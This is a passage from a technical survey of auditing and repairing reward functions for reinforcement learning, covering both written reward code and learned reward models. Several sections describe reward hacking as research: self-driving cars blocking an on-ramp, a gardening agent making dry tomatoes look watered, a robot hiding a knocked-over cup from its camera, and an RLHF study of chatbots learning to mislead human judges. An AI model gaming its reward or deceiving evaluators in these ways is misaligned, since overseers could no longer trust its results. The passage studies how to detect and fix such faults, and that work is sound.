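Obj-Disco comes closer than ARGO to showing what behaviour a reward produces, because it examines a policy trained on the reward. The audit therefore requires at least one training run, and it can't reveal a flaw that the run never exploited. Each objective also has to follow a smooth trend across the checkpoints, such as steady growth or growth that levels off, so the method could miss bad behaviour that appears suddenly or rises and then falls.

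### Tracing a score to parts of the network

The methods so far treat the network as a device with inputs and outputs. An auditor can also look inside. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides a software library for this, based on the fact that the last step of a typical reward model is simple arithmetic:

r = w · h + b

The vector h is the network's final internal state, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Each layer adds to h, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per part of the network. These contributions resemble the components of reward code, except that they have no names.

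In a program that adds up separate terms, deleting a term changes the total by exactly that term's value. Nadaf tested whether parts of a network behave similarly. For a pair of answers, the library takes one part's output on the worse answer, inserts it while the network processes the better answer, and measures how much the score changes. It repeats this for all 64 parts.

The parts with the largest contributions were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. In one pair, a part of the last layer contributed 5.60 to the difference in score, more than any other part, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing a part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31. Across the pairs tested, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Early parts affect everything after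 them, while other parts can make up for the loss of a late one.

Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, so the averages could change a lot with more data. But even a few such cases show that an auditor can't treat a list of contributions as a list of causes. The replacement test is more informative and takes about half an hour per pair.

The library also looks for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts. It finds a direction by comparing the network's state on texts with and without some quality, then checks whether pushing the state in that direction raises the score. For the Skywork reward model, pushing towards "confidence" raised the score, and pushing towards "hedging" raised it almost as much. These are near-opposites, so the two directions probably share something that neither label describes. In a separate test with two pairs of texts, the same model scored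 confident answers lower.

### Do the labels describe what the model measures?

Some researchers build reward models to be readable from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features:

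r = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the starting point, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. That is far more than the three terms in Eureka's reward for object rotation, but an auditor can list them and see which ones raised or lowered a score.

This structure does not have to make the model worse. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the largest version scored 73.6, while a conventional model nearly twice its size scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's features with random ones before training, the score fell to 68.4.

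The feature labels are the weak point. There are too many features to label by hand, so GPT-4o described each one from sentences that activate it. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations". Of its three printed examples, one warns against asking for sensitive information by email, another proposes a discussion of equality, and the third is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. The feature may respond to a polite way of ending an answer as much as to ethics. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", also responds to advice to live frugally and use aliases.

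Zhang and colleagues tested one safety feature by increasing its weight. Scores rose for safe answers to safety-related prompts and hardly changed elsewhere, which is good evidence that this feature is active where its label implies. But this feature had the strongest statistical link to safety, so the result doesn't show that the labels on thousands of others are accurate.

ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, has just 19 named outputs, or heads. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained each head to predict ratings from an existing dataset (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). A small network then weights the heads according to the prompt, so that safety can count more for a dangerous request than for a mathematics problem.

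The heads' full names are more informative than the short labels people tend to use. The only head specifically about safety predicts whether an answer would count as safe in the BeaverTails dataset. Five heads concern computer code. Two score helpfulness, one trained on human ratings and the other on ratings from GPT-4, so a reader who sees a high "helpfulness" score needs to know which head produced it.

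Even an accurate name may hide what else a head responds to. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their heads correlated strongly with verbosity, so a long answer could gain on many of them at once. They corrected each head by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity head:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity on one reference dataset. Some correlation may remain on other kinds of text.

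Testing a label requires pairs of answers that differ in the named quality and little else. An informal audit of ArmoRM, posted online in 2026, tested a few heads this way. The verbosity head gave the wordier answer a higher score in 95% of 200 such pairs. On ordinary preference pairs, it favoured the answer that people had chosen only 39% of the time. This is not evidence against the label, because people may have preferred shorter answers.

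The same audit reported results for heads called "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", none of which appear in the published list of 19. It is unclear which outputs those results describe, so the audit can't show whether ArmoRM's labels are accurate in general. An auditor can also give the wrong name to an output that was correctly labelled.

Names in reward code can also be misleading, as Eureka's backwards `angular_velocity_penalty` showed, but a reader can check the name against the formula next to it. A learned reward model's "safety" head has no comparable formula to read, so an auditor has to build test cases and measure the head's output.

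### Auditing a vision-language score

The goal of a vision-language score is written as a sentence, which seems to make the score easier to understand, but the pretrained model determines what the score responds to. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023) used CLIP, a pretrained model that compares images with sentences. With one-sentence prompts, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. They linked the failures they saw to known weaknesses of vision-language models, such as poor spatial reasoning and trouble with unrealistic-looking images.

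An auditor can vary the prompt, the image or the state of the simulator. Two prompts with the same meaning should give nearly the same ranking of a set of images. The auditor can also make the prompt deliberately wrong. If "the red face is on top" and "the blue face is on top" give almost the same ranking, the score isn't tracking the colour of the face.

An engineer can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the image. In a simulator, the engineer can place the cube exactly at its target, then half a turn away, then behind the fingers, and compare the scores. Changing only the camera angle or the background shows whether the score depends on something irrelevant to the task. Different failures may still get similar scores, as *RDA* argued.

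A score map plots the score against one or two variables, such as the angle of the cube. The score should rise towards the target, with no second peak elsewhere. Rocamonde and colleagues drew such maps for a simple task in which a car climbs a hill. The score had a more useful shape when they gave the scene realistic textures, although the task was the same. So a complete audit covers the images the agent will produce as well as the sentence and the pretrained model.

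Mapping the reward becomes impractical when a task has many variables. A robot hand with 20 joints has 10²⁰ configurations, even if each joint is tried at only ten positions. Test images can then cover only the situations somebody thought of, and the policy may reach others during training.

### Faults in the code around the network

A learned reward also depends on ordinary code that prepares its inputs, and studying the weights will not reveal a mistake in that code. A dispute over a published RLHF experiment shows how much such code can matter. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied whether RLHF makes chatbots better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, the chatbot received a story and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it.

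Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but never the story. It could not check arguments against the facts, so it could only reward those that sounded right. The code also cut the stories given to the chatbot so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

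Chandna and colleagues first suspected a problem when they reran the experiment and the trained chatbots chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. This led them to check the code, where they traced both problems to particular lines.

They then repeated only one of the original settings, using the full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they used the new model but cut the stories as before, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text mattered. But even with the cuts, the chatbot no longer got worse as its reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole original result.

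Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real human judges also lack time to check long texts. But their paper had not mentioned this limit, which readers need to know about to interpret the result.

An auditor could have discovered that the story was missing without reading any code, by substituting a different story and checking whether the reward changed. Reading the code was still the quickest way to find the cause. The code in a learned reward is as readable as anything Eureka writes, but people can just as easily fail to read it.

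### How faithful is a readable summary?

A readable explanation of a reward model still needs to be tested, and *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the answers that the model scored. An explainer compares two answers and names a behaviour, such as giving a concrete example, that supposedly earned one of them the higher score. A language model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the reward should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

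He and colleagues also used the results as training data to teach explainers to favour explanations that had passed both tests. The table shows the results for one reward model. The last column is a separate measure of how well the explanations predict which answer the reward model scores higher.

| Source of the explanations | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both | Predicts the preference |
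|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with preset attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Best trained explainer | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

Even the best explainer's explanations failed at least one test more than half the time. Across all three reward models in the study, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35–38% of the time, and the trained explainers' passed 38–48% of the time. The rewriting may have caused some failures, since it is hard to add an example to an answer without also making it longer. But the gap between the last two columns suggests a problem with summaries in general. An explanation can predict the score well by identifying something that usually accompanies a high score, even if that isn't what caused it.

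The same caution applies to ARGO's 76% and Obj-Disco's 90%, which measure how well a summary matches the reward on answers like those already seen. Training moves a chatbot towards whatever scores highest, which may depend on preferences the summary omits. Reading code avoids this problem because the program is the reward, although a reader can still misunderstand it.

These methods can uncover preferences that nobody wrote down or intended, and they have a measured error rate. The papers on Eureka, Text2Reward and GRACE report no such rate for people who read the generated programs. The methods are more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a rubric suggests that a reward model favours confident errors, an auditor can test this by writing a few and scoring them with the model, but a rubric that lists no such fault leaves nothing specific to check.

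## Repairing a fault in each kind of reward

Supporters of reward code argue that a fault is easier to fix in a program than in a neural network. Suppose a simulated humanoid has learned to run fast, but so unsteadily that a real robot would soon fall. An engineer can fix a reward program by adding a line that subtracts reward for unsteadiness. If the reward comes from a neural network, people can compare more videos of the humanoid running, and engineers can retrain the network on their choices. Engineers can also keep the program and add a small network that learns to correct its output. Researchers have tried all three repairs, but not on the same fault.

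### Comments on a running humanoid

Ma and colleagues used Eureka to teach a humanoid to run with a natural gait, which is hard to express as a task metric. GPT-4 wrote one program per round instead of the usual 16, and a person's written comment replaced the automatic summary of training.

| Round | Main changes to the reward program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards forward speed; penalises energy use, joints at their limits and falling | Forward squat jumps |
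| 2 | Adds terms for alternating legs, an upright torso and feet on the ground | A duck walk with a very low torso |
| 3 | Doubles the weight on an upright torso; penalises a low torso and rewards height | Hopping on one foot |
| 4 | Adds terms for using both legs equally and for slow rotation | Not described; the person asked GPT-4 to restore the low-torso penalty |
| 5 | Restores the low-torso penalty | The gait shown to users |

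Twenty students then watched two videos, one of this robot and one of the robot trained on the best reward from an ordinary Eureka search. Fifteen preferred the robot that had learned from the comments, although it ran 26% slower (5.58 against 7.53 in the simulator's units). If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But everyone watched the same two videos, so the vote doesn't show how reliably comments improve a gait.

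The experiment didn't repair the fast robot's reward either, because GPT-4 began with a new program. The result shows that comments can steer GPT-4 towards a reward that produces a steadier gait, but it doesn't show that a few edits would have fixed the existing reward.

The first three comments describe only the robot's movement. The fourth is about the reward function, because the person had noticed that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty. The person may have compared the programs or only read the summary that GPT-4 wrote under each one. This is the only sign in the experiment that reading helped anyone, and nobody measured how much the restored penalty changed the gait. GPT-4 had also dropped the reward for height in the same revision. Nobody asked for it back, and the final program lacks it.

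The comments also left a faulty line in place. From the second round on, the program has a line that is meant to discourage jumping by counting zeros at positions 54 and 55 of the robot's list of observations, which it labels as the feet. According to the environment code in the same paper, those positions hold the forces on two joints, and the force sensor readings come later in the list. The line also adds up the zeros across all the robots that train in parallel and subtracts the same total from each, so a robot that jumps loses no more reward than one that doesn't. The person commenting found neither mistake, though a careful reader could have, and still got a gait that most users preferred.

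### Text2Reward's rounds of feedback

Xie and colleagues tested written feedback on a task called Stack Cube, in which a robot arm has to pick up a cube, place it on another, let go and leave it still. GPT-4's first reward programs didn't solve the task reliably. After two rounds of comments, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% for programs that GPT-4 had first written with a worked example in the prompt. Programs written without an example improved less. Each group contained only three programs. Some of the improvement may also have come from the extra attempts, because the experiment had no comparison group in which GPT-4 tried again without comments.

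In another case, they asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, and it ended up the wrong way up. A comment that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up" led to a new program and a policy that made the robot lie down as intended. Checking the first program against the instruction would not have shown which orientation was right, because the instruction didn't specify one.

The people commenting saw a video and a learning curve but no code. They were the researchers themselves, playing ordinary users, so their comments may have been more useful than those of real users.

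In both papers, code was easier to repair mainly because a language model could edit it. This is an advantage over a network, but it doesn't show that a person who reads the code can repair it more easily than a network.

### Retraining on new preferences

To repair a learned reward model, people compare runs of the unsteady humanoid with steadier ones, and engineers retrain the network to give the preferred runs a higher total reward. Nobody has to know why the robot is unsteady. But if all the steadier runs are also slower, the network may learn to reward slowness. An engineer who repairs reward code by adding a penalty on torso rotation at least knows that the new line contains no term for speed.

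*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares networks that learn from preferences with programs that a language model edits in response to preferences. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six reward programs, a simulator trains a policy on each, and a person picks the best and worst videos of the results. GPT-4 then receives the code behind both videos, along with the values of their reward components, before writing the next six programs. Each round takes nine comparisons: five to pick the best of six videos and four to pick the worst of the remaining five. Choosing among the five winners at the end takes another four, for a total of 5 × 9 + 4 = 49.

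The table shows results for the running humanoid, scored by its forward speed. Simulated judges supplied the preferences. PEBBLE did best among the methods that train a reward network.

| Method | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward network (PEBBLE) | 49 | 3.67 |
| Reward network (PEBBLE) | 1,500 | 4.08 |
| Reward network (PEBBLE) | 15,000 | 6.16 |
| Reward code without feedback | 0 | 8.31 |
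| Reward code with feedback | 49 | 9.23 |

Reward code with feedback beat the best network by 3.07 points, but the code already led by 2.14 points without any feedback. GPT-4 had the environment's code and a description of the task, while the network started from nothing. The gap therefore reflects the information GPT-4 had beforehand more than which kind of reward is easier to repair. Fixing a single fault in a network that already worked well might also take far fewer than 15,000 comparisons.

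When real volunteers chose the videos, the humanoid scored 8.39, only 1% more than without feedback. Across five tasks, their choices improved scores by about 18% on average, but more than half of that improvement came from one task with a small flying robot. The humanoid's score is its speed, so these figures don't measure whether the feedback made it steadier.

Yu and colleagues left four of their nine tasks out of the trials with volunteers. Three were so simple that GPT-4 wrote correct rewards without feedback. In the fourth, a robot dog had to follow randomly chosen speed commands, and people couldn't easily tell from a video whether it had obeyed. Any repair that relies on watching behaviour is limited by what people can see, whether the reward is a program or a network.

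### Adding a learned correction to a written reward

A written reward may be right in most situations and badly wrong in a few. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn only a correction:

r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and g is a neural network. The method works as follows:

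1. An engineer supplies the written reward and a reference policy, which need not be good. For the humanoid, it could be an older, slower gait. The correction g starts at zero.
2. A policy trains on the current sum of the written reward and the correction.
3. People compare runs of this policy with runs of the reference policy.
4. A script separates the pairs that the written reward ranks as people did from the pairs it ranks differently.
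5. Training adjusts g to match people's choices, but penalises two kinds of correction. One is any correction to runs in pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The other is any correction to the preferred run in pairs that it ranked wrongly.
6. The process repeats from step 2, and the penalties become weaker over time.

The penalty on correcting preferred runs settles which run's reward to change. Suppose the written reward gives an unsteady run a total of 6 and a steady run 4, but people prefer the steady one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those totals imply only a 12% chance of that choice. Adding 4 to the steady run's total or subtracting 4 from the unsteady run's would raise the chance to 88%, and the penalty favours subtracting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this is usually right, because most known cases of reward hacking (agents earning high reward in unintended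 ways) come from rewards that are too high somewhere.

They tested the method on four simulated problems with known faults. One fault resembles the humanoid's. A reward for average traffic speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp, so that other cars couldn't join and slow the traffic down. In the other problems, a reward for insulin treatment favoured low costs over the patient's health, a reward for pandemic rules left out the political damage from lockdowns, and a gardening agent could make dry tomatoes look watered.

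After two updates, the method beat every alternative on three of the four problems and tied on the traffic problem with a method that learned a whole reward network from preferences. By the end of the experiments, it had matched or beaten every alternative on all four. Training the correction on preferences alone, without the penalties, gave lower and less stable results. The results are averages over three training runs. The preferences came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when human judges make mistakes.

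The repair also has a modest theoretical guarantee. With unlimited data and error-free preferences, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

An auditor can read only part of the repaired reward. The original terms are still there, but the network's correction can outweigh them in any state. An engineer could log the correction separately and look for states where it is large, because the written reward is probably wrong there. That might reveal enough to fix the program by hand and discard the network. The experiments measured how well the policies performed and did not test whether people could use the correction this way.

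### Changing the weight of a named output

An engineer can repair some learned reward models much as they would edit code. ArmoRM has 19 named outputs, and the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built with a sparse autoencoder has thousands of labelled features. An engineer can change the weight on one of these without collecting new judgments. If a reward model for the humanoid had separate outputs for speed and steadiness, the engineer could give steadiness more weight. But this repair works only if the model has an output for the fault and that output measures what it is labelled as measuring.

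When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on one safety feature, the reward changed mainly where they intended, but we can't infer from this how a chatbot trained on the adjusted reward would behave. Named outputs may also overlap. For example, before ArmoRM's designers corrected for verbosity, increasing the weight on most of its outputs could have rewarded longer answers too.

### Small edits and large changes in behaviour

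An edit to reward code can have an exact, local effect. If an engineer raises the weight of the wobble penalty by 0.3, the reward at each step falls by 0.3 times the wobble and stays the same where there is none. The engineer can calculate the new total for every recorded run before training anything. The engineer can also rescore old runs with a retrained reward model, but retraining may have changed the reward in situations unrelated to wobble.

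However, the trained behaviour depends on the trade-off between all the terms in the reward, so a local change in the reward may have no effect on behaviour or a very large one. Suppose the humanoid can choose among three gaits, and its reward at each step is speed minus a weight times wobble. The figures below are invented.

| Gait | Speed | Wobble | Reward at weight 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 1.2 | At 2.0 |
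|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 7.5 | 3 | **6.0** | **4.8** | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Steady run | 5.5 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | **4.3** | 3.5 |
| Crawl | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4.0** |

Raising the weight on the wobble penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change the robot's behavior, because sprinting still earns the most reward. A smaller increase, from 0.9 to 1.2, produces the steady run the engineer wanted. At 2.0, the robot crawls, even though the reward for speed is unchanged. The same would happen if a network supplied the wobble penalty, because the agent responds only to the total reward.

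Eureka's humanoid went through a similar series of changes, from squat jumps to a duck walk to hopping. Some of GPT-4's edits also affected other terms in the reward. The low-torso "penalty" replaces the running total with −1 instead of subtracting from it, so a robot that dips below the threshold at that step loses its reward for speed as well.

Learned repairs can also have unexpected effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the performance of competing methods swing or decline as the number of preferences grew, and they explain that small changes in a reward can cause large changes in a policy. Their own repaired rewards reliably trained new policies from different random starts. With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved on the traffic and pandemic problems, but it eventually got worse on the insulin problem, which a test limited to the original length of training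 would have missed.

Every kind of reward needs new tests after a repair. The tests should run for at least as long as the final training and use the same algorithm, because changing the algorithm can reverse which of two rewards works better.

### Cost, traceability and new faults

Testing a repair can take far longer than making it. Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train a policy for each task in the set that includes Stack Cube. An ICPL experiment trains 30 policies, which took Yu and colleagues up to a day on one graphics processor. Engineers who repair reward code don't have to collect comparisons or train a reward network, but they still have to test the repair.

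| Repair | What people supply | Record of the change | Where new faults may arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | A diagnosis, or a comment for a language model | The changed lines | A new term may be wrong, or a rewrite may drop an earlier fix |
| Retrain the network | Comparisons of runs | The new comparisons and a new set of weights | Rewards may change in situations that nobody compared |
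| Add a learned correction | Comparisons and a reference policy | The original code and the size of the correction at each step | The correction may be wrong in states that the compared runs never reached |
| Reweight a named output | A choice of output and weight | One changed number | The output may respond to more than its label suggests |

Code has its clearest advantage when someone wants to undo a repair. An engineer can restore an earlier version of a network or a program equally easily, but this also removes every later repair. If the program is made of separate terms, the engineer can delete the one that caused trouble and keep the rest. The person commenting on Eureka's humanoid instead restored a lost penalty, with a single request.

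## Tasks that readable reward code cannot cover

Most of the reward programs discussed so far read exact numbers from a simulator, such as a cube's orientation or the distance from a gripper to a handle. Comparing code with a neural network is fair there because both can receive the same facts. A robot in a real kitchen has camera images instead, and a chatbot's answer is a string of text. No variable holds "the room is tidy" or "the answer is helpful", so something must infer this from the images or text before a program can reward it.

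### Reward code that reads pixels

In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write programs that find objects with conventional image processing. Given the first frame of a task and a frame of the finished task, GPT-4 proposed sub-tasks and wrote a script to check each one. In a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the scripts identify the agent as a red shape with three corners, the key as a yellow shape with more than four, and the door as a yellow rectangle. The program counts the key as picked up when it is no longer in the image.

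These rules are easy to understand, but they describe the image rather than the task. For example, a key also disappears from the image when something else covers it. Venuto and colleagues report trouble with shadows, overlapping objects and similar colours. In MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the arm is almost the same colour as the objects it handles.

In a task where a robot pushes a block to a target, the reward is (d₀ − d) / d₀, where d₀ is the block's initial distance from the target and d is its current distance. If the block starts 100 pixels away and is now 25 away, the reward is 0.75. If a shadow shifts the detected position by 15 pixels towards or away from the target, the reward becomes 0.9 or 0.6. A reader can't find this detection error by reading the formula, even though the formula is as clear as it would be in a simulator.

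Venuto and colleagues considered having people check the scripts but thought this would not scale because the scripts are complex, so they used an automatic test. Each sub-task had to succeed in two expert trajectories and in no more than a small share of 100 random ones. One script, for finding an M-shaped block, failed 11 times before GPT-4 produced a version that worked. That version checks for a large blue shape with more than four corners. An agent in training behaves neither like an expert nor at random, so it may still reach images that a script misclassifies despite having passed the test.

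*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared reward code with rewards that come more directly from a model. It covered web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and MetaWorld. Only one method, AI feedback, worked in all four domains. In this method, a model compares pairs of observations, and a network learns a reward from the model's choices. How well reward code worked depended heavily on whether the program had suitable variables to read.

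The table shows success rates in MetaWorld.

| Source of the reward | Input | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | Images | None | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Images | Expert demonstrations | 79% |
| Code by GPT-4o | State variables | None | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o | State variables | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | State variables | None | 0% |
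| Code by Llama 3 70B | State variables | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
| AI feedback from PaliGemma | Images | None | 72% |

The three best results are too close to separate, with standard errors of 6 to 8 points. GPT-4o's code mostly failed until the researchers gave it an explanation of the environment in addition to the state variables. AI feedback also struggled on one MetaWorld task, where it succeeded only 15% of the time. The researchers improved it by fine-tuning PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, on captioned images.

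These results are dated, because GPT-4o and Llama 3 are far behind current models. The gap between the two suggests that a stronger model needs less help. The comparison may also have been unfair to code, because in the three text-based domains the printed instructions were to write code that "will help make progress towards the goal", with no mention of a reward. But code written by a much better model would still need some way to extract facts from pixels.

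### Programs that read a list of objects

A program stays readable if it receives objects instead of pixels. Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tried this on four Atari games in *OCALM*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a short description of each game and definitions of its objects, with properties such as position and colour. The model first wrote functions for relations between objects, such as whether a chicken has collided with a car, then wrote a reward that could use those functions. Finally, it rescaled the reward to lie between −1 and 1.

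The table gives average game scores over three training runs. The last column shows scores for rewards that GPT-4 Turbo wrote directly, without the steps for relations and scaling.

| Game | Trained on the real score | Trained on OCALM's reward | Trained on the direct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 |

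In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the zero to a bug that stops the direct version from finding the player's chicken. The printed program seems to have another fault. It treats y = 0 as the top of the screen, so y falls as the chicken climbs, yet it rewards increases in y and penalises decreases. If its variable `dy` is the change in y since the last frame, the program penalises climbing four pixels by 0.075 and rewards going back four with 0.025. A reader can find this mistake without running the game because the program is written in terms of chickens and positions.

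The programs are this clear because the object list comes from the game's memory, which holds exact positions. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that a learned object detector could supply the list from images instead. The reward program could then stay the same, but it would rely on a neural network to detect whether there was a chicken and where it was.

### A formula for a helpful answer

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, replaced a chatbot's reward model with a short formula. For open-ended questions, it is:

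reward = (words / 100) × (share of three-word sequences that are unique) × (relevance to the question)

A 200-word answer with 90% unique sequences and a relevance of 0.8 scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. For questions with one definite answer, the formula drops the length term and measures relevance to a reference answer instead.

Kim and Seo trained chatbots on this formula, on parts of it and on learned reward models. The table shows results for one of their datasets. The first column of figures shows how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, and the second shows the chatbot's score on a broad set of language tasks.

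| Reward | Preferred by GPT-4 | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length only | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length and non-repetition | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Full formula | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| Learned reward model (StarlingRM-34B) | 44.0% | 17.3 |

The formula kept much of the learned model's gain in preference and avoided its damage to other abilities, but it was much worse at judging individual answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward picks the better of two answers, the formula was right 59.5% of the time and StarlingRM 85.1%. On reasoning questions, the figures were 57.0% and 90.6%. Kim and Seo aimed at general helpfulness and say their study does not cover safety or reasoning.

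The open-ended formula also has no term for truth. In one sample answer that Kim and Seo print, a chatbot trained on the full formula says that turkeys are believed to have "migrated to the New World in great numbers". Turkeys are native to the Americas, but the answer is relevant, fairly long and not repetitive, and the open-ended formula rewards only those qualities.

The formula is less readable than it looks because a neural network called Contriever calculates relevance and GPT-4 classifies questions as open-ended or not. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4's classifications and agreed with about 83%. Replacing the classifications with random ones lowered the language-task score from 34.9 to 28.4. A person can check only length and repetition by counting, and a chatbot trained on those two alone scored 13.1.

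### Checkers for constraints and a model for the rest

Newer language models can write programs that handle more tasks that depend on meaning. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each search topic to grade documents for relevance. On three collections, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it graded the documents itself. The programs run in a sandbox that blocks network access and calls to models, so they can't rely on a hidden neural network.

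One program for the question of when the Salvation Army was founded checks for a sentence with a founding phrase and the year 1865 or 1878. It can do this because Opus wrote the likely answers into the code. Grading existing documents is also easier than rewarding an agent that learns from the score, because the agent could learn to put the phrase and the year into any answer.

Programs do less well at choosing the better of two open-ended answers. In *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026), small committees of generated programs agreed with the reference preferences 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The system can pass uncertain cases to a language model. The researchers also trained a reward network on the programs' verdicts, but anyone who uses that network as a reward has to audit weights instead of code.

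Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, divide the work before training starts. One language model extracts constraints of a few fixed types from each prompt, such as word counts, required or forbidden words, and list formats. It then compiles them into Python checkers. Another writes a rubric of weighted criteria for that prompt. Anything about meaning, facts or style stays out of the code, and a model judges it by scoring the answer against the rubric and as a whole. The reward is:

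reward = (rubric score + share of checkers passed + α · overall score) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1. If the prompt has no checkable constraints, the checker term disappears and the 2 becomes a 1. During training, α falls from 1 to 0, so the checkers' weight rises from a third to a half.

Suppose a prompt asks for a polite refusal of at most 80 words that avoids the word "unfortunately". A gracious answer of 95 words passes the word checker but fails the length checker, and the model gives it 0.9 on both other scores. A curt answer of 75 words passes both checkers, and the model gives it 0.6 on both other scores. The gracious answer gets the higher reward at the start of training, 0.77 to 0.73, but the curt one gets the higher reward by the end, 0.80 to 0.70. An auditor who had read both checkers would still need the model's scores and the current value of α to know which answer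 training favoured.

Weng and colleagues tested the checkers on 100 prompts with 16 answers each. When the reward included the checkers, the top-ranked answer met every checkable constraint in 69.5% of scorings, up from 48.0%. Some improvement was inevitable because the same checkers were used to measure it. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of quality, the checkers raised the overall score only from 84.7 to 85.1.

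The checkers are short and easy to read, but the automatic validation confirms only that each one runs on a test input. A checker that counted characters instead of words would still pass. Weng and colleagues recommend auditing the checkers before deployment.

### A network behind a function call

Mixed rewards can also look like ordinary code. Suppose a household robot has to put a cup back in its place on a shelf, and its reward is:

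reward = 0.5 · detector(image, "cup upright") + 0.5 · exp(−5d)

Here d is the cup's distance in metres from its place, and `detector` returns a number from 0 to 1. The program has two named components, equal weights and no obvious mistakes. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Detector | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright in its place | 0.95 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cup on its side in its place | 0.10 | 0 | 0.55 |
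| Cup on its side in its place, with the gripper hiding it from the camera | 0.90 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the third case, the robot gets nearly full reward for blocking the view of a cup it has knocked over. Whether this happens depends on the detector's weights, which aren't in the reward program.

The readable part still helps. The detector's output lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.5, so an error in it can change the reward by at most 0.5 at any step. An auditor can also log the two terms separately and look for runs in which the detector's score jumps while the cup stays still. But installing a new version of the detector changes the reward without any edit to the reward program, so a line-by-line comparison of the program won't reveal the change.

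An auditor therefore has to follow every function call until it ends in arithmetic or a measurement. For `detector`, that means finding out which network it loads, how the code crops the image, and what it returns when no cup is in view. Any learned component then needs its own tests, like those for a vision-language score. The auditor also has to trace the distance d, which is exact in a simulator but in a kitchen may come from a second network that estimates the cup's position. Running the program in a sandbox like the one Agichtein and colleagues use would expose such calls, because a program that depends on a model would stop working.

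An engineer could make the reward fully readable by deleting the detector and keeping only the distance term. But this program would be easier to audit only because it no longer checks whether the cup is upright, and the robot would earn full reward for a cup lying on its side in the right place. If a simulator provides the cup's exact angle, the engineer could use that instead of the detector, and the program would be both readable and closer to the goal.

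## How people can review reward code in practice

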